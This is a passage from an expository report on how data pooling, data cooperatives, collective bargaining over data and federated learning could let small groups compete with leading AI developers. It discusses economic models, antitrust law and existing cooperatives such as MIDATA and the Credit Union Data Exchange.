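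Jones and Tonetti also warn that a right to opt out of data sales could have much the same effect as a ban. People who lose privacy but receive none of the money have good reason to opt out.

### Pools of fixed size and pools that grow

How much the ban lowers consumption depends on how many firms could otherwise have shared data. In the working paper's optimum, about 100,000 firms each learn from 56% of all the others' data. By the formula above, that gives a firm about 56,000 times as much data, relative to its output, as it would have under the ban. Even with η at only 0.06, this is enough to double consumption per person.

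Sharing also affects growth. In the long run, consumption per person grows at the rate

g = [1/(σ − 1) + η/(1 − η)] × n

where n is the growth rate of the population, set at 2%, and σ measures how easily one firm's product can replace another's, set at 4. The first term reflects the greater variety of products in a larger economy and gives 0.67%. The second term reflects shared data, adds about 0.13 percentage points, and disappears under a ban. Jones and Tonetti show in the online appendix to *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that the second term comes from the non-rivalry of data. It remains even when they remove the advantage that large firms otherwise have in production.

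Jones and Tonetti write that if every firm sold its data to only ten others, growth would be no faster than under a ban on sharing, because the number of firms learning from each dataset would stay at ten however large the economy became. If every firm instead sold to a quarter of the others, that number would rise with the economy, and growth would be as fast as with unlimited sharing.

But a pool of ten partners is still much better than a ban. If each firm could use all of its ten partners' data, it would have 11 times as much data as it would alone. With everything else in the model unchanged, output per person would be about 17% higher than under the ban. This gain comes only once, and over the next fifty years the pool's members would fall about 6% further behind an economy in which sharing kept expanding.

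If sales were limited to a quarter of firms, each firm would have a quarter as much outside data, but output per person would be only about 8% lower than if firms sold the same data to everyone. The loss is small because the formula has strongly diminishing returns, so a firm that already learns from 100,000 others loses little when three quarters of them drop out.

These calculations support pools that can grow and suggest that excluding a few buyers need not greatly reduce the benefits of sharing. Hospitals in a region that form a data cooperative with a fixed membership get a one-time improvement. They can do better if the cooperative admits new hospitals as they open or exchanges data with other cooperatives. Data holders could also share with everyone except the market leaders, as Vincent and colleagues suggest. In the model, leaving out five firms in 100,000 would make almost no difference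 to anyone else. But the model's firms are all small and identical, so it does not measure what society would lose if the excluded firms were the ones that could make the best use of the data.

Restrictions also become harder to maintain as a pool grows, because each new member, such as a hospital, is another place from which a leading developer might obtain the data. A national pool cannot grow beyond its country, so the trustee Prewitt imagines for a medium-sized country's medical records would always have fewer patients to learn from than a similar body in China. Jones and Tonetti think such differences in size might matter more for data than for ideas, which eventually spread across borders as people move and talk.

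The model also gives a reason for pooling that does not depend on the growth rate. Because firms benefit from one another's data, they would like to merge into a single firm that covers the whole economy. Hospitals in separate networks, for example, could train a more accurate diagnostic program if they merged. A pool could give them the same program while they remained independent, so it might reduce the pressure towards concentration that non-rivalry creates.

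### Data that is useful only to its owner

The Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research centre, objects that one firm's data is often of little use to another. Tesla might organise its driving records so differently from Waymo's that neither company could learn from the other's. The centre cites a survey by Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University, who asked engineers and executives how they would use exported Facebook data to build a competing product. Nicholas and Weinberg concluded that the exports contained too little to reproduce Facebook and were too closely tailored to it to be useful for much else.

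In a second example, assessors in a bankruptcy at the casino company Caesars valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, more than any of its other assets. According to an official report, however, the programme would probably be hard to sell, because another company would struggle to combine it with its own.

The model still works mathematically if firms cannot learn from each other, although the Center for Growth and Opportunity claims otherwise. Other firms' data drops out of the formula, and each firm is left with its own, as it is under the ban. But the practical objection is serious, because the large loss of output under a ban depends on 100,000 firms being able to learn from one another. Jones and Tonetti say that the model fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. With 1,000 firms in the industry, the same formula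 implies that losing shared data would reduce output per person by about a third instead of a half.

Pooling data achieves less when the data is of little use outside the organization that collected it, but a leading developer also gains less by taking it. For example, a casino's loyalty records would be of little use to a leading developer, and the casino's competitors would lose little if it kept them to itself. Restrictions matter most, and pools are most useful, where many organizations record the same thing in similar ways, as hospitals do with their scans.

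### Two uses of the same record

The two models disagree largely because they concern different uses of data. The buyer in *Too Much Data* uses data to predict something about particular people, while the firms in Jones and Tonetti's model use it to improve a product that everyone can buy. Jones and Tonetti deliberately leave out firms that use data to charge some customers more or to refuse insurance to the sick, and in their model one person's data never reveals anything about another.

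An insurer could use a mammogram to raise the premiums of the patient and her sister, while a hospital could use the same scan to train a model that finds tumours in other women. *Too Much Data* gives a reason to keep the scan from the insurer, and Jones and Tonetti's model gives a reason to share it with many hospitals. A limit on all sales would force a choice between these two goals, which a limit on how data may be used can avoid.

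In *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, Galperti, Liu and Perego (2024) give further theoretical support for limits based on use. They study an online marketplace that buys shoppers' data and tells a merchant something about each shopper. Suppose one shopper would pay £10 for a product and another would pay £20. If the merchant cannot tell them apart, it may charge both £10. The first shopper gains nothing from the purchase but saves the second £10 by being there. The price the marketplace pays for the first shopper's data does not fully reflect this saving, so too few such shoppers sell their data. In some cases, nobody sells any.

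This can happen even if no one's data reveals anything about anyone else. It tends to happen when the marketplace puts more weight on the interests of shoppers than on those of the merchant, because otherwise it has no reason to hide what shoppers would pay. Galperti and colleagues show that any of three remedies would make the market efficient. The government could tax some types of data and subsidise others, or the price of data could depend on its intended use. Alternatively, shoppers could hand their data to a data union, which would decide how much to sell and divide the proceeds among them.

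The data union works because it considers effects that each shopper would ignore. A union could similarly help Adam and Ben by refusing an offer that neither could safely refuse alone. But Galperti and colleagues assume a union that perfectly serves its members. The officials of a real union or cooperative could have interests of their own, so its governance matters. A union that only wanted to maximise its members' income might sell to the leading AI developer if that developer paid the most. The theory shows that a union can make data sales fairer and more efficient, but gives no reason to expect that it would reduce the concentration of AI power.

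Banning data sales can also raise the price of the service that collects the data. Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026), in *Privacy for Sale*, point out that a company that earns money from its customers' data may charge them less to attract more of them. Suppose that an app costs £5 without data sales and £4 with them, and that the least interested customer values the lost privacy at £1. A keener customer gains from the discount if they value their lost privacy at 50p, but is worse off if they value it at £3.

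The effect of a ban therefore depends partly on whether the people who most want the product also care most about privacy. If they do, a ban can protect them, though customers who want the product less may prefer the discount. If they care less about privacy than others, data sales can leave them better off than a ban would. Dworczak and colleagues compare a ban with unrestricted sales and with a market in which companies can make binding promises not to sell. They find that any of the three can be best for all consumers, but that the market is the safest compromise, because it leaves nobody worse off than at least one of the other two arrangements, and neither of those is ever better for everyone. This weakens Véliz's argument that banning the trade would help consumers, but does not address Véliz's other argument, that some things should not be for sale at any price.

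### The case for compulsory sharing

If firms hoard data that others could use, the government could make them share it. Mayer-Schoenberger (2025), in *Why Data Should Be Shared*, argues for such rules, especially for non-personal data. The argument begins with the same feedback between data and customers that Dinneen and Vagle describe. About twenty years ago, Google trained its spellchecker on its users' typing mistakes, and no competitor had comparable data. Google now handles nine in ten internet searches. According to surveys that Mayer-Schoenberger cites, organisations never use at least 80% of the data they collect.

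Mayer-Schoenberger considers the alternatives to a duty to share data inadequate. Breaking up a large company does not stop the next one from growing in the same way. People seldom use the rights they have over their data, even if they care about privacy. Ownership rights would require buyers to negotiate licences, which large companies can manage more easily than start-ups. A duty to share would avoid these negotiations and reward companies for good ideas about data instead of for possessing it.

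Mayer-Schoenberger's argument directly challenges the idea of restricting private data, but its main precedents are narrower than its conclusion, because in each one a dominant company had to share with others. In the 1950s, an antitrust settlement required the telephone company AT&T to let other American firms use its transistor patents for free, and start-ups used them to help build Silicon Valley. More recently, an antitrust case has required Google to give competitors access to some of its data, and European rules require large platforms to share some of theirs with smaller ones.

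A duty to share data that applied equally to everyone could strengthen the leading developers. They would gain access to the data of thousands of smaller firms and, if Vincent and colleagues are right, would profit more from it than anyone else. A duty that applied only to the leaders is compatible with restricting private data, since small groups could keep their own data from the leaders while using what the leaders had to publish. It would also give newcomers access to data that the leaders collected before any limits existed.

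In their slides, Jones and Tonetti list several possible harms of forced sharing, including that firms may collect less data if they must give it away and that markets for data may unravel. They also suggest a narrower duty, such as requiring airlines to share safety data after a crash. The emphasis on non-personal data avoids most of the problem of Adam and Ben, but it would also exclude medical records, which are among the most valuable data for small groups to pool.

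### Power that the models do not count

Neither main model includes political power or the risk that one owner could come to control the most capable AI systems. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that people may want privacy to hide dissident activities, but they treat the loss of that privacy only as a cost to the person concerned. Their measure of total welfare does not change when money moves from users to the platform, and they do not consider what the platform might do with the wealth and knowledge it accumulates.

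In Jones and Tonetti's model, when one firm replaces another, the new owner makes the same product, so society loses nothing. They therefore treat a firm's fear of replacement as a purely private concern that leads it to share too little data. All firms in the model are equally small, so no sale of data can give one of them lasting control over the rest. Jones and Tonetti do discuss competition in a short article, *consumers should own their data*, where they predict that barriers to entry would fall if Tesla's customers could sell their driving data to its competitors. This prediction depends on those competitors having enough computing power and money to use the data.

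The omission matters because it affects how much efficiency people should be willing to give up. Suppose that control of AI by a single owner would be as bad for everyone else as losing half their consumption. A limit that lowers output by 8%, like the rule that firms may sell data to only a quarter of the others, would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of this outcome by about 16 percentage points. If excluding the leading developers lowered output by 0.5%, a reduction of one point would be enough. Neither model can show how much a limit on data would reduce that chance, which depends on how much the leaders need the data and whether anyone else could use it to catch up.

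## Data cooperatives and collective bargaining over data

A group that wants to use its own data to catch up with leading AI developers needs someone to control the pooled data, decide who may use it and spend what it earns. Real organisations, unlike the data unions economists can assume, don't always serve their members perfectly. They differ in who owns them, who votes, what people can take with them when they leave and who gets the money. These differences largely determine whether a leading developer can buy access to the data.

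### Six ways to hold the same records

Suppose 10,000 delivery riders in one city keep records of their trips, including routes, pay and the waiting time at each restaurant. An AI developer that wants to build a delivery-planning system offers £1 million for all the records, or £100 per rider.

If the riders had formed a data cooperative, they would own the organisation that holds the pool, and each would normally have one vote on the offer, however many trips they had recorded. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) defines such a body as a member-owned organisation whose members contribute data voluntarily, control its use together and share the benefits fairly. Members still own their data, and the cooperative only looks after it. The paper reserves the name for bodies that follow the seven principles of the cooperative movement, such as voluntary membership and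 democratic control. A cooperative is a specific legal form in most countries, but according to *Data cooperative*, a glossary article in the journal Internet Policy Review, some organisations that use the name do not have that form.

The riders' records could also end up in five other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who decides on the £1 million offer | What a rider who leaves can do | Who gets the money |
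|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | The riders, or a board they elect | Withdraw their records from future use | The riders, who share it or spend it together |
| Data trust | Trustees, who must follow the trust deed and serve the riders' interests | Whatever the deed allows | Whoever the deed names |
| Data union | A negotiator with a mandate from the riders | Drop out of the deal and bargain alone | Mainly the individual riders |
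| Industry consortium | The delivery companies that recorded the trips | Nothing, because riders are not members | The companies |
| Data marketplace | Each rider separately | Take down their own listing | Each rider who sells |
| Open commons | Nobody, because the developer can already use the records | Stop adding records | Nobody |

A data union mainly bargains with outsiders, while a cooperative also governs how its members use the data themselves. The riders' cooperative could turn down the £1 million and use the records to find out which restaurants waste riders' time. A union need not hold any data. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (Malchik and Feigenbaum, 2022) presents a design for software that moves websites up or down a member's search results according to labels, such as those for pages with pop-ups or cookie banners. An organisation that managed the labels could steer its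 members away from sites with bad practices and so coordinate a boycott or a data strike.

A data trust need not be independent of whoever collected the data. Mendonça and colleagues give the example of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that set up a trust to manage its own patients' records.

The word "commons" can also mean either resources that anyone may use or resources that a defined community governs by its own rules, a distinction Garrido-Merchán (2026) draws in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. Only a community-governed commons can keep a leading developer out.

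A member who leaves a data cooperative can't fully withdraw their data, as they could withdraw their savings from a credit union, a bank owned by its customers. A rider who leaves can stop future sales, but earlier buyers keep their copies of the data and any models they trained on it. The records of those who stay also reveal something about the rider who left, because of the data externality. In a partial remedy developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), buyers send their programs to the cooperative, which runs them and returns only the results. Because the cooperative never hands over the records, it can leave out a former member's the next time it runs a program.

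### From copying costs to a "capital singularity"

Vincent and colleagues base their case for collective bargaining on the price of information. Suppose a laboratory spends £1 million finding out which of 1,000 alloys resist rust. Copying the results costs almost nothing, so once several people have copies and compete to sell them, the price falls towards zero and the laboratory cannot recover its money. Societies have dealt with this through patents and copyright, secrecy, public funding of research and tolerance of monopolies. Vincent and colleagues regard these as ad hoc fixes that worked reasonably well until the internet and then AI disrupted them.

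The price falls this far only if buyers can get the same information elsewhere. A laboratory that keeps its full results private can still charge for answers to individual questions. Many people also produce information for reasons other than money, as open-source programmers do. Vincent and colleagues agree, but expect such people to stop if they come to believe that their contributions mainly strengthen private companies.

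There are signs of this in Common Voice, a project of the Firefox maker Mozilla to which more than half a million people have contributed speech recordings. *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (Gillin, 2026) reports that after generative AI arrived, some of the communities involved began to ask who benefits when AI companies absorb open datasets. Some still preferred fully open licences, while others wanted more control or payment. This only partly supports Vincent and colleagues' fear, since the communities asked for different terms rather than giving up.

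Vincent and colleagues next argue that AI makes public information easier to exploit. The laboratory could once publish its results and keep its lead for a while, because few people could work out what the results implied. AI can now do much of that analysis cheaply. It can also extract an article's ideas without copying the wording, and copyright protects only the wording. Vincent and colleagues expect producers to respond by keeping more secrets or investing less. However, AI also makes information cheaper to produce. If it cut the cost of the alloy tests from £1 million to £100,000, the laboratory would have far less to recover and might run more tests, even if the results sold for less. Whether producers invest less depends on whether their income falls faster than their costs, and Vincent and colleagues consider mainly the income.

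Vincent and colleagues argue that the gains will flow to capital. For example, everyone can find a promising drug in public data, but few can afford to test it. They therefore predict that AI will make large pools of money earn higher returns than small ones. But even if the gains go to capital, they need not go to a single owner, because rich companies can compete with one another. If five of them could afford to develop the same drug and none could patent it, competition would pass much of the gain to patients.

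For that, Vincent and colleagues need one more step, which they call a "capital singularity". In this scenario, investors discover that the surest way to profit from AI is to pool as much capital as possible and let a few people or AI agents decide how to use it. Each merger makes the combined company stronger than its parts were separately, so the process has no natural stopping point. In the extreme case, a single actor ends up with nearly all the capital, information and market power. Vincent and colleagues add that the winner would probably be reckless, because any competitor that slowed down for safety would have fallen behind.

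Higher returns alone would probably produce a capital singularity only slowly. Suppose that one company has 60% of all capital and earns 10% a year, while another has 40% and earns 8%. If both reinvest everything, the larger company's share rises to 68% after 20 years and 79% after 50. A singularity within a few decades would therefore require mergers, or a gap in returns that kept widening as the larger company grew. Governments can block mergers, and very large organisations may become harder to run well. Vincent and colleagues present the singularity as an extreme. Their case for bargaining does not depend on it, since a world in which four or five companies took most of the gains would also be highly concentrated.

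As a remedy, Vincent and colleagues propose that trusted representatives hold the information of large classes of producers in a state between private and public. The representatives would release it gradually, on negotiated terms that might restrict what the resulting models may do, require developers to report how they use the data, or promise later payments. Vincent and colleagues also expect AI developers to get better data this way, because people take more care over what they contribute when they have a stake in the result.

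A representative can bargain only over information that has not yet spread. If the laboratory's results are already public, no representative can take them back, and a developer that is refused new results could commission its own tests. Prewitt therefore thinks intermediaries have focused too much on protecting existing data and should instead give people the confidence to produce deeper data than anyone now has, because intermediaries have no leverage without something unique to offer.

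Bargaining could also strengthen the leading developers if it simply puts a price on data. They could easily pay £50 million for a licence that a small group could not afford. A fee set as a share of revenue, as Chan and colleagues proposed for a national data trust, would avoid this.

### Who would have to act

Vincent and colleagues set out an agenda for six groups:

- People who produce information, such as journalists and scientists, should form joint ventures that pool their data and negotiate licences, and should close off the ways in which developers can train on it without negotiating.
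- Competition authorities should publish guidance or rules stating that these joint ventures are legal.
- Machine learning researchers should find better ways to estimate how much particular data contributes to a model.
- Designers should create tools that let people see and control how others use their data.
- Those who work on AI safety should fund and campaign for collective bargaining.
- Large technology companies should accept it, partly because they need customers who can afford their products.

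The research on estimating contributions would help sellers most, because the riders cannot tell whether £1 million is a good price, while the developer can find out by training one model with their records and one without. Support from large technology companies seems the least likely part of the plan. They might all benefit if their customers stayed prosperous, but each would do best if the others paid for it.

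Vincent and colleagues also consider relying on regulation or open models instead. They doubt that governments can coordinate across borders or withstand the developers' political influence, and they think open models may not help enough if the best proprietary models stay ahead or if using any model well takes a lot of capital. Yet the first step of their own plan is to ask regulators for legal protection, and the developers could use that influence to block it.

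### When a representative overrules its members

Suppose the riders reject the £1 million by 6,000 votes to 4,000. The developer then privately offers £50 to each rider who wanted to sell, and half of them accept. It now has a fifth of the records for £100,000. If the formula for text that Kasy reproduces also applied to delivery records, the part of the model's error due to limited data would be only about 57% higher than with all the records. The developer might well be satisfied with that, and the other 8,000 riders would have lost much of their bargaining power.

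Prewitt concludes that an intermediary that merely carries out each member's wishes will never counterbalance concentrated power, and that an effective one, like a trade union, must sometimes act against individual members' preferences for the sake of the group. Prewitt adds that one person's data can never be neatly separated from what it shows about the rest of the world, so no single person's preference should always decide what happens to it. This conflicts with Mendonça and colleagues' definition, in which members keep ownership of their own data, because a cooperative that fits that definition could not stop the 2,000 riders from selling.

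However, the riders' case supports only the power to stop members from selling elsewhere, not the power to make unwilling people contribute. If 500 riders refused to contribute, the cooperative would lose 5% of its records, and by the same formula the error from limited data would rise by only about 1.4%, so it could easily let them refuse. Separate sales do much more damage because they give the data to the company the other riders are trying to bargain with.

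Prewitt's two thought experiments support the same conclusion. The first is the single trustee for the medical records of a country's public hospitals. A patient who objects to any use of their records for AI would find it hard to leave without emigrating. Under Prewitt's principle, the trustee could overrule the patient. It would seldom need to, because a model trained on 97% of a country's records should be nearly as good as one trained on all of them. Rare diseases are an exception, since a few dozen refusals might remove most of the known cases.

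The trustee has a much better reason to overrule a hospital that wants to make its own deal, since one large hospital might have enough scans to satisfy a developer. Patients could also undermine the pool, because European data protection law gives them a right to take their data elsewhere (Guanyabens, 2020, *SALUSCOOP*) and a developer could pay them to do so.

The second thought experiment concerns data that does not exist yet. A country passes a law that allows private intermediaries to operate under strict protections. Two years later, brain implants improve greatly. In most places people adopt them warily, knowing that foreign companies will train AI on the recordings. In this country, leading professionals in each field form intermediaries that protect them, adopt the implants enthusiastically, and use the recordings to train models they own together. These models become the best in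 the world in their fields.

These professionals agree to the rules before they produce any data, so overruling one of them later is easier to justify than overruling a hospital patient. The rules would be harder to enforce, however, because each person's data is worth so much more. A developer might need only a dozen of the best surgeons and could offer each of them a fortune to leave. The intermediary could claim their recordings permanently, but few kinds of data are as intimate as brain recordings, and surgeons have good reason to keep the right to withdraw them. A milder rule would let members withdraw their recordings at any time but forbid them to sell recordings to anyone else for several years. That would protect the group's bargaining power without forcing members to let others keep recordings of their brains.

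### Free riders and managers

Even if no member sells data separately, some riders may leave the work to others. If the cooperative persuades the developer not to use trip records to lower pay, riders who never joined will benefit too. Such free riding harms a data pool less than a fishery because data is non-rival. But somebody still has to clean, document and protect the records, as Garrido-Merchán points out, and that labour is scarce.

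Garrido-Merchán draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, in many cases for centuries. These communities tended to define clearly who could use the resource, link what people took to what they contributed, and punish rule-breakers mildly at first and then more severely. The riders could follow their example by letting only those who upload their trips use the tools built from that data. They could not withhold a better contract from riders who don't upload if it covered every rider in the city.

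Managers may also come to run the cooperative for their own benefit. A rider with one vote in 10,000 has little reason to study an AI licence, so the staff will make most decisions. If their salaries depend on licence income, they may favour selling to a leading developer even when the riders would reject the sale if they understood it. *Data cooperative* warns that many cooperatives turn into ordinary hierarchical organisations unless they keep teaching their members how to govern them.

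A pool must be large to bargain effectively, but each member's vote counts for less as the pool grows. A federation of smaller pools can ease this conflict. More than 900 electricity cooperatives serve over half of the land area of the United States, according to *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025). The cooperatives share infrastructure, while local members control each one. Riders in each city could likewise govern their own data pool and join with riders in other cities to bargain.

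### The law on joint bargaining

If the riders of two cities agreed on a minimum price for their records, competition authorities might treat them as a cartel. American antitrust law exempts employees who form a union, but riders who sell data act as independent businesses. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid them more. Courts could take a similar view of a data strike by freelance writers seeking higher licence fees. Vincent and colleagues suggest that legal doubts may be the most fundamental obstacle to their plan, since fear of antitrust lawsuits could stop data producers from organising.

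Antitrust law does allow some joint selling. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the blanket licences through which organisations of composers sell the use of millions of songs are not automatically illegal, partly because no composer could offer such a licence alone. The riders could argue that a complete record of deliveries in a city is also a new product that none of them could offer alone. Farmers have much clearer protection, because a 1922 law allows them to market their produce jointly. More than half of American farmers now belong to a cooperative. In a chapter included by Nicole and colleagues, the head of an American cooperative association credits the success of farm cooperatives partly to such antitrust rules, along with tax advantages and technical help from the government.

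Vincent and colleagues want a similar safe harbour for producers of information. They add that US states might be able to provide one, because federal antitrust law generally does not apply to arrangements that a state adopts as its own policy and supervises.

The licences that would do most to limit concentration are those that exclude only the market leaders, but a safe harbour for joint pricing might not cover them. If competing suppliers agree not to sell to a particular customer, authorities may treat the agreement as a boycott, so legislators would have to permit such exclusions explicitly.

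Joint selling can also do harm, whatever its purpose. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create a "labor cartel" that is unhealthy for markets. For example, an organisation that represented every radiologist in a country could charge so much for labelling scans that only the leading developers could pay. That would hurt the hospitals' own data pool more than the companies it was meant to rival. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by legally protecting joint bargaining only when the buyer is very large, and by requiring affordable terms for other buyers.

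### What existing bodies have achieved

Data cooperatives are still rare and mostly small, according to 16 experts interviewed in late 2024 and cited in the Project Liberty Institute's *From Theory to Action*. Health data cooperatives, such as MIDATA in Switzerland, are among the largest and most successful.

MIDATA is a true cooperative. Any Swiss resident can apply to join and vote on its rules, board and auditors, as MIDATA's *Become a member* explains, and people can also keep their data there without joining. Online Info's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, which reproduces Swiss register data, listed it as active in June 2026. Researchers and companies ask account holders for permission to analyse their data, and those who agree earn money for the cooperative rather than for themselves. *The Academic Viewpoint on Patient Data Ownership* reports that MIDATA puts any profit into its own upkeep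 or into research. Account holders therefore have no personal financial reason to sell data through the cooperative, but each can still decide individually whether to share it. Because of this individual choice, MIDATA is the kind of broker that Prewitt thinks can never be a counterweight. The same is true of healthbank, another Swiss cooperative, founded in 2013, which also let each user decide what to share, according to *healthbank* (Gunz, Eleveld and colleagues, 2018).

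Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for ride-hailing and delivery drivers, began in 2019, according to DRK Foundation's *Model & Strategy*. Its free app showed drivers when and where they earned most. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that the cooperative planned to support itself by selling combined data to local governments. The Rockefeller Foundation also supported it. By March 2024, its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory listed its stage of development as "reflection and introspection" and its difficulties as finding funding and competing for market share. The entry listed only ten members and ten workers, which suggests that it counted staff rather than everyone who used the app. The app has since passed to a research project at Princeton University, according to Worker's Algorithm Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*. Drivers can still use it for free,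 but their data now contributes to research instead of earning income for a business they own.

Farmers' cooperatives have raised money more easily because they can charge members for a service. *Data cooperative* mentions the Grower's Information Services Cooperative, which found a niche among food growers, and SAOS, a Scottish agricultural organisation that relies entirely on dues. A fee-paying cooperative does not have to sell its data to survive, so it can more easily refuse an offer from a leading developer.

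The Credit Union Data Exchange (CUDX) instead pools data from whole institutions. Trellance, a technology company, founded it in 2023 with the Filene Research Institute and several credit unions. According to Nicole and colleagues, credit unions own the exchange and their leaders hold every board seat. The exchange removes names from the records it combines. It plans to sell access to approved investors, retailers and financial technology firms and share the income with the credit unions. It is therefore a cooperative of institutions, but to the people whose transactions it pools it resembles an industry consortium, because they can vote in their credit union but not in the exchange.

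CUDX has grown slowly, even though the credit unions it could recruit already exist. CUInsight's *Trellance announces search for 100 credit unions* reported that Trellance was initially looking for 100 credit unions, each of which would hold the encryption keys to its own data. By February 2025 the pool covered just over four million people, according to CU Times' *Credit Union Data Exchange Partners With Trellance to Expand Data Access* (2025). That is about 3% of the 142 million Americans who belong to credit unions. Trellance was also paying for participants' first year through a data-sharing agreement, so the exchange depended heavily on one supplier. In the presentation *Who Goes First?*, CUDX's director set a target of over five million people and said the exchange still had to find commercial buyers. The director blamed a cycle in which credit unions wait for useful products that CUDX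 cannot build without their data.

In an interview with MIT Sloan, the computer scientist Alex Pentland imagined a group of credit unions with 50 million members that could give new companies the data they needed to compete with established technology firms. CUDX is aiming for 5 million members. Its cooperative form also doesn't ensure that newcomers benefit, because it wouldn't stop the board from approving a leading AI developer as a buyer.

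Mozilla Data Collective, which grew partly out of experience with Common Voice, is a marketplace rather than a cooperative. Since it launched in November 2025, contributors have been able to share data openly, limit it to research or certain countries, or ask for payment, as Gillin describes. A community that dislikes the leading developers can refuse to share its data with them, but it cannot stop another community from selling them similar recordings.

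None of these bodies is known to have made a leading developer change how it trains or deploys its models. Prewitt blames the lack of successful examples partly on the law, calling the undefined legal status of data intermediaries an "insurmountable obstacle" to organising from below. There has been some progress, such as a template that Serpentine Arts Technologies, part of a London gallery, has developed for the UK. But MIDATA, Driver's Seat and CUDX all set themselves up under existing law. Driver's Seat and CUDX struggled later, mainly because they had too little data to attract customers and too few customers to pay for collecting more. Prewitt's other explanation, that intermediaries need data nobody else has, better explains their difficulties. Ride-hailing companies already record every trip their drivers make, and large banks have their own transaction records.

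Pooled data has had more influence on governments. FairFare, a tool that *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024) lists alongside Driver's Seat, combines drivers' records to show how much of each fare the platform keeps. Labour organisers say it helped shape and pass a 2024 Colorado bill that called for platforms to disclose more about their operations. The drivers needed only enough records to show legislators what the platforms had not disclosed, so it did not matter that the platforms already had the data. Co-operative News' *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes cooperatives in the digital economy, was still asking how to turn "scattered experiments" into an economy that people govern together.

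## How a small group can train a model on pooled data

A cooperative that refuses to sell its data to a leading developer can still train its own model by following Prewitt's strategy of combining closed data with an open-weight model.

### Closed data and a borrowed model

Suppose the hospitals in one region want a model that reads mammograms. They could start from an open-weight general model, so they would not have to pay for pre-training, which is by far the most expensive stage. They would supply the scans, doctors who can interpret them and enough computing power for fine-tuning. A leading developer could start from the same model, but it would not have the scans.

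Prewitt expects such models to compete in particular fields, not in general ability. General ability comes from very broad data and a great deal of computing power, and a million mammograms would not help a model draft contracts or write software. But in a field with few public examples, a lack of data may hold back even the best general model, and the group can supply that data.

The strategy also depends on the quality of the borrowed model, which may fall further behind the frontier as new general training data runs short and developers get better at turning computing power into capability. Prewitt therefore wants governments to help keep this gap as small as safety allows and to avoid overregulating models behind the frontier.

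### From a shared store to federated averaging

The simplest way to pool data is to copy everyone's records into one store and train on them as usual. Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine (ATOM), an American consortium, does this with data from government, industry and universities, according to the 2026 review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. A shared store lets the group inspect and clean all its data together, but anyone who runs the store, or breaks into it, can copy everything. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* (2023) concludes that merging private datasets would in theory be the best solution for drug research, but that confidentiality and intellectual property make it unworkable.

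Federated learning leaves the records where they are. In its standard form, federated averaging, a coordinator sends the current model to every member. Each member trains its copy on its own records for a while and returns the new parameters. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to members with more records, and sends out the result for the next round. For three hospitals, the new value of each parameter is

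w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + (n₃/n) × w₃

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the values that the hospitals return, n₁, n₂ and n₃ are their numbers of records, and n is the total. If the hospitals have 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 records, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose that one parameter determines how strongly the model treats a bright spot as a sign of cancer, and that the hospitals return values of 3, 2 and 1. The new value is

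0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.5

The largest hospital has more weight than the other two together. If it had returned 2 instead of 1, the average would have risen by 0.6, but the same change at the smallest hospital would have raised the average by only 0.1. The shared model will therefore mostly suit the largest hospital's scanners and patients. Equal weights would give the hospitals the same influence, but each record at the smallest hospital would count six times as much as one at the largest. The smallest hospital may do better to fine-tune the finished model on its own records.

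The largest hospital dominates the result but gains the least from pooling. If the formula for text that Kasy reproduces also applied to scans, pooling would cut the error due to limited data by about 48% for the smallest hospital and 13% for the largest. The largest could reasonably ask for more than a copy of the model in return for its data.

Federated averaging usually beats training alone by a modest amount when members' data differ. In NVIDIA's *Training Federated AI Models to Predict Protein Properties*, for example, several sites train a model to predict where in a cell a protein is found. Average accuracy rose from 78.8% with separate models to 81.7% with federated averaging.

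### What the updates reveal

The coordinator in the example never sees a scan, but it does see that the smallest hospital returned a 3. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the changes to them can carry detailed traces of the training records. If a hospital trained on a single scan before reporting back, its update would depend on that scan alone, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the image. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLEXOLMO* that federated learning remains open to attacks on the messages that members exchange.

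Secure aggregation hides each member's update from the coordinator. In one common version, every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts. Call the hospitals A, B and C, in order of size. Their weighted contributions are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. Suppose A and B agree on 5, A and C on 8, and B and C on 4:

- A sends 0.3 + 5 + 8 = 13.3
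- B sends 0.6 − 5 + 4 = −0.4
- C sends 0.6 − 8 − 4 = −11.4

The three messages add up to 1.5, the correct average, because the secret numbers cancel out. In practice, the hospitals would draw the secret numbers from such a large range that the coordinator could learn nothing from a single message.

The members can still learn something about each other's updates. C can subtract its own 0.6 from the average and find that A and B contributed 0.9 between them. If B and C share their numbers, they can work out exactly what A sent. Secure aggregation therefore protects a hospital better in a pool of fifty than in a pool of three. The method also makes it harder to find a member who sends faulty updates, or to reward one whose data was especially useful, because nobody can see what each member sent.

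It also does not protect the finished model, which may have memorised some of the records. Members can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Experts trained apart

In federated averaging, all members must train at the same time, and each member's data affects every parameter. If a member leaves, the others cannot remove the influence of its data without retraining. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI and several universities released in July 2025, avoids both problems by letting members train separate parts of a model whenever they like and combine them afterwards.

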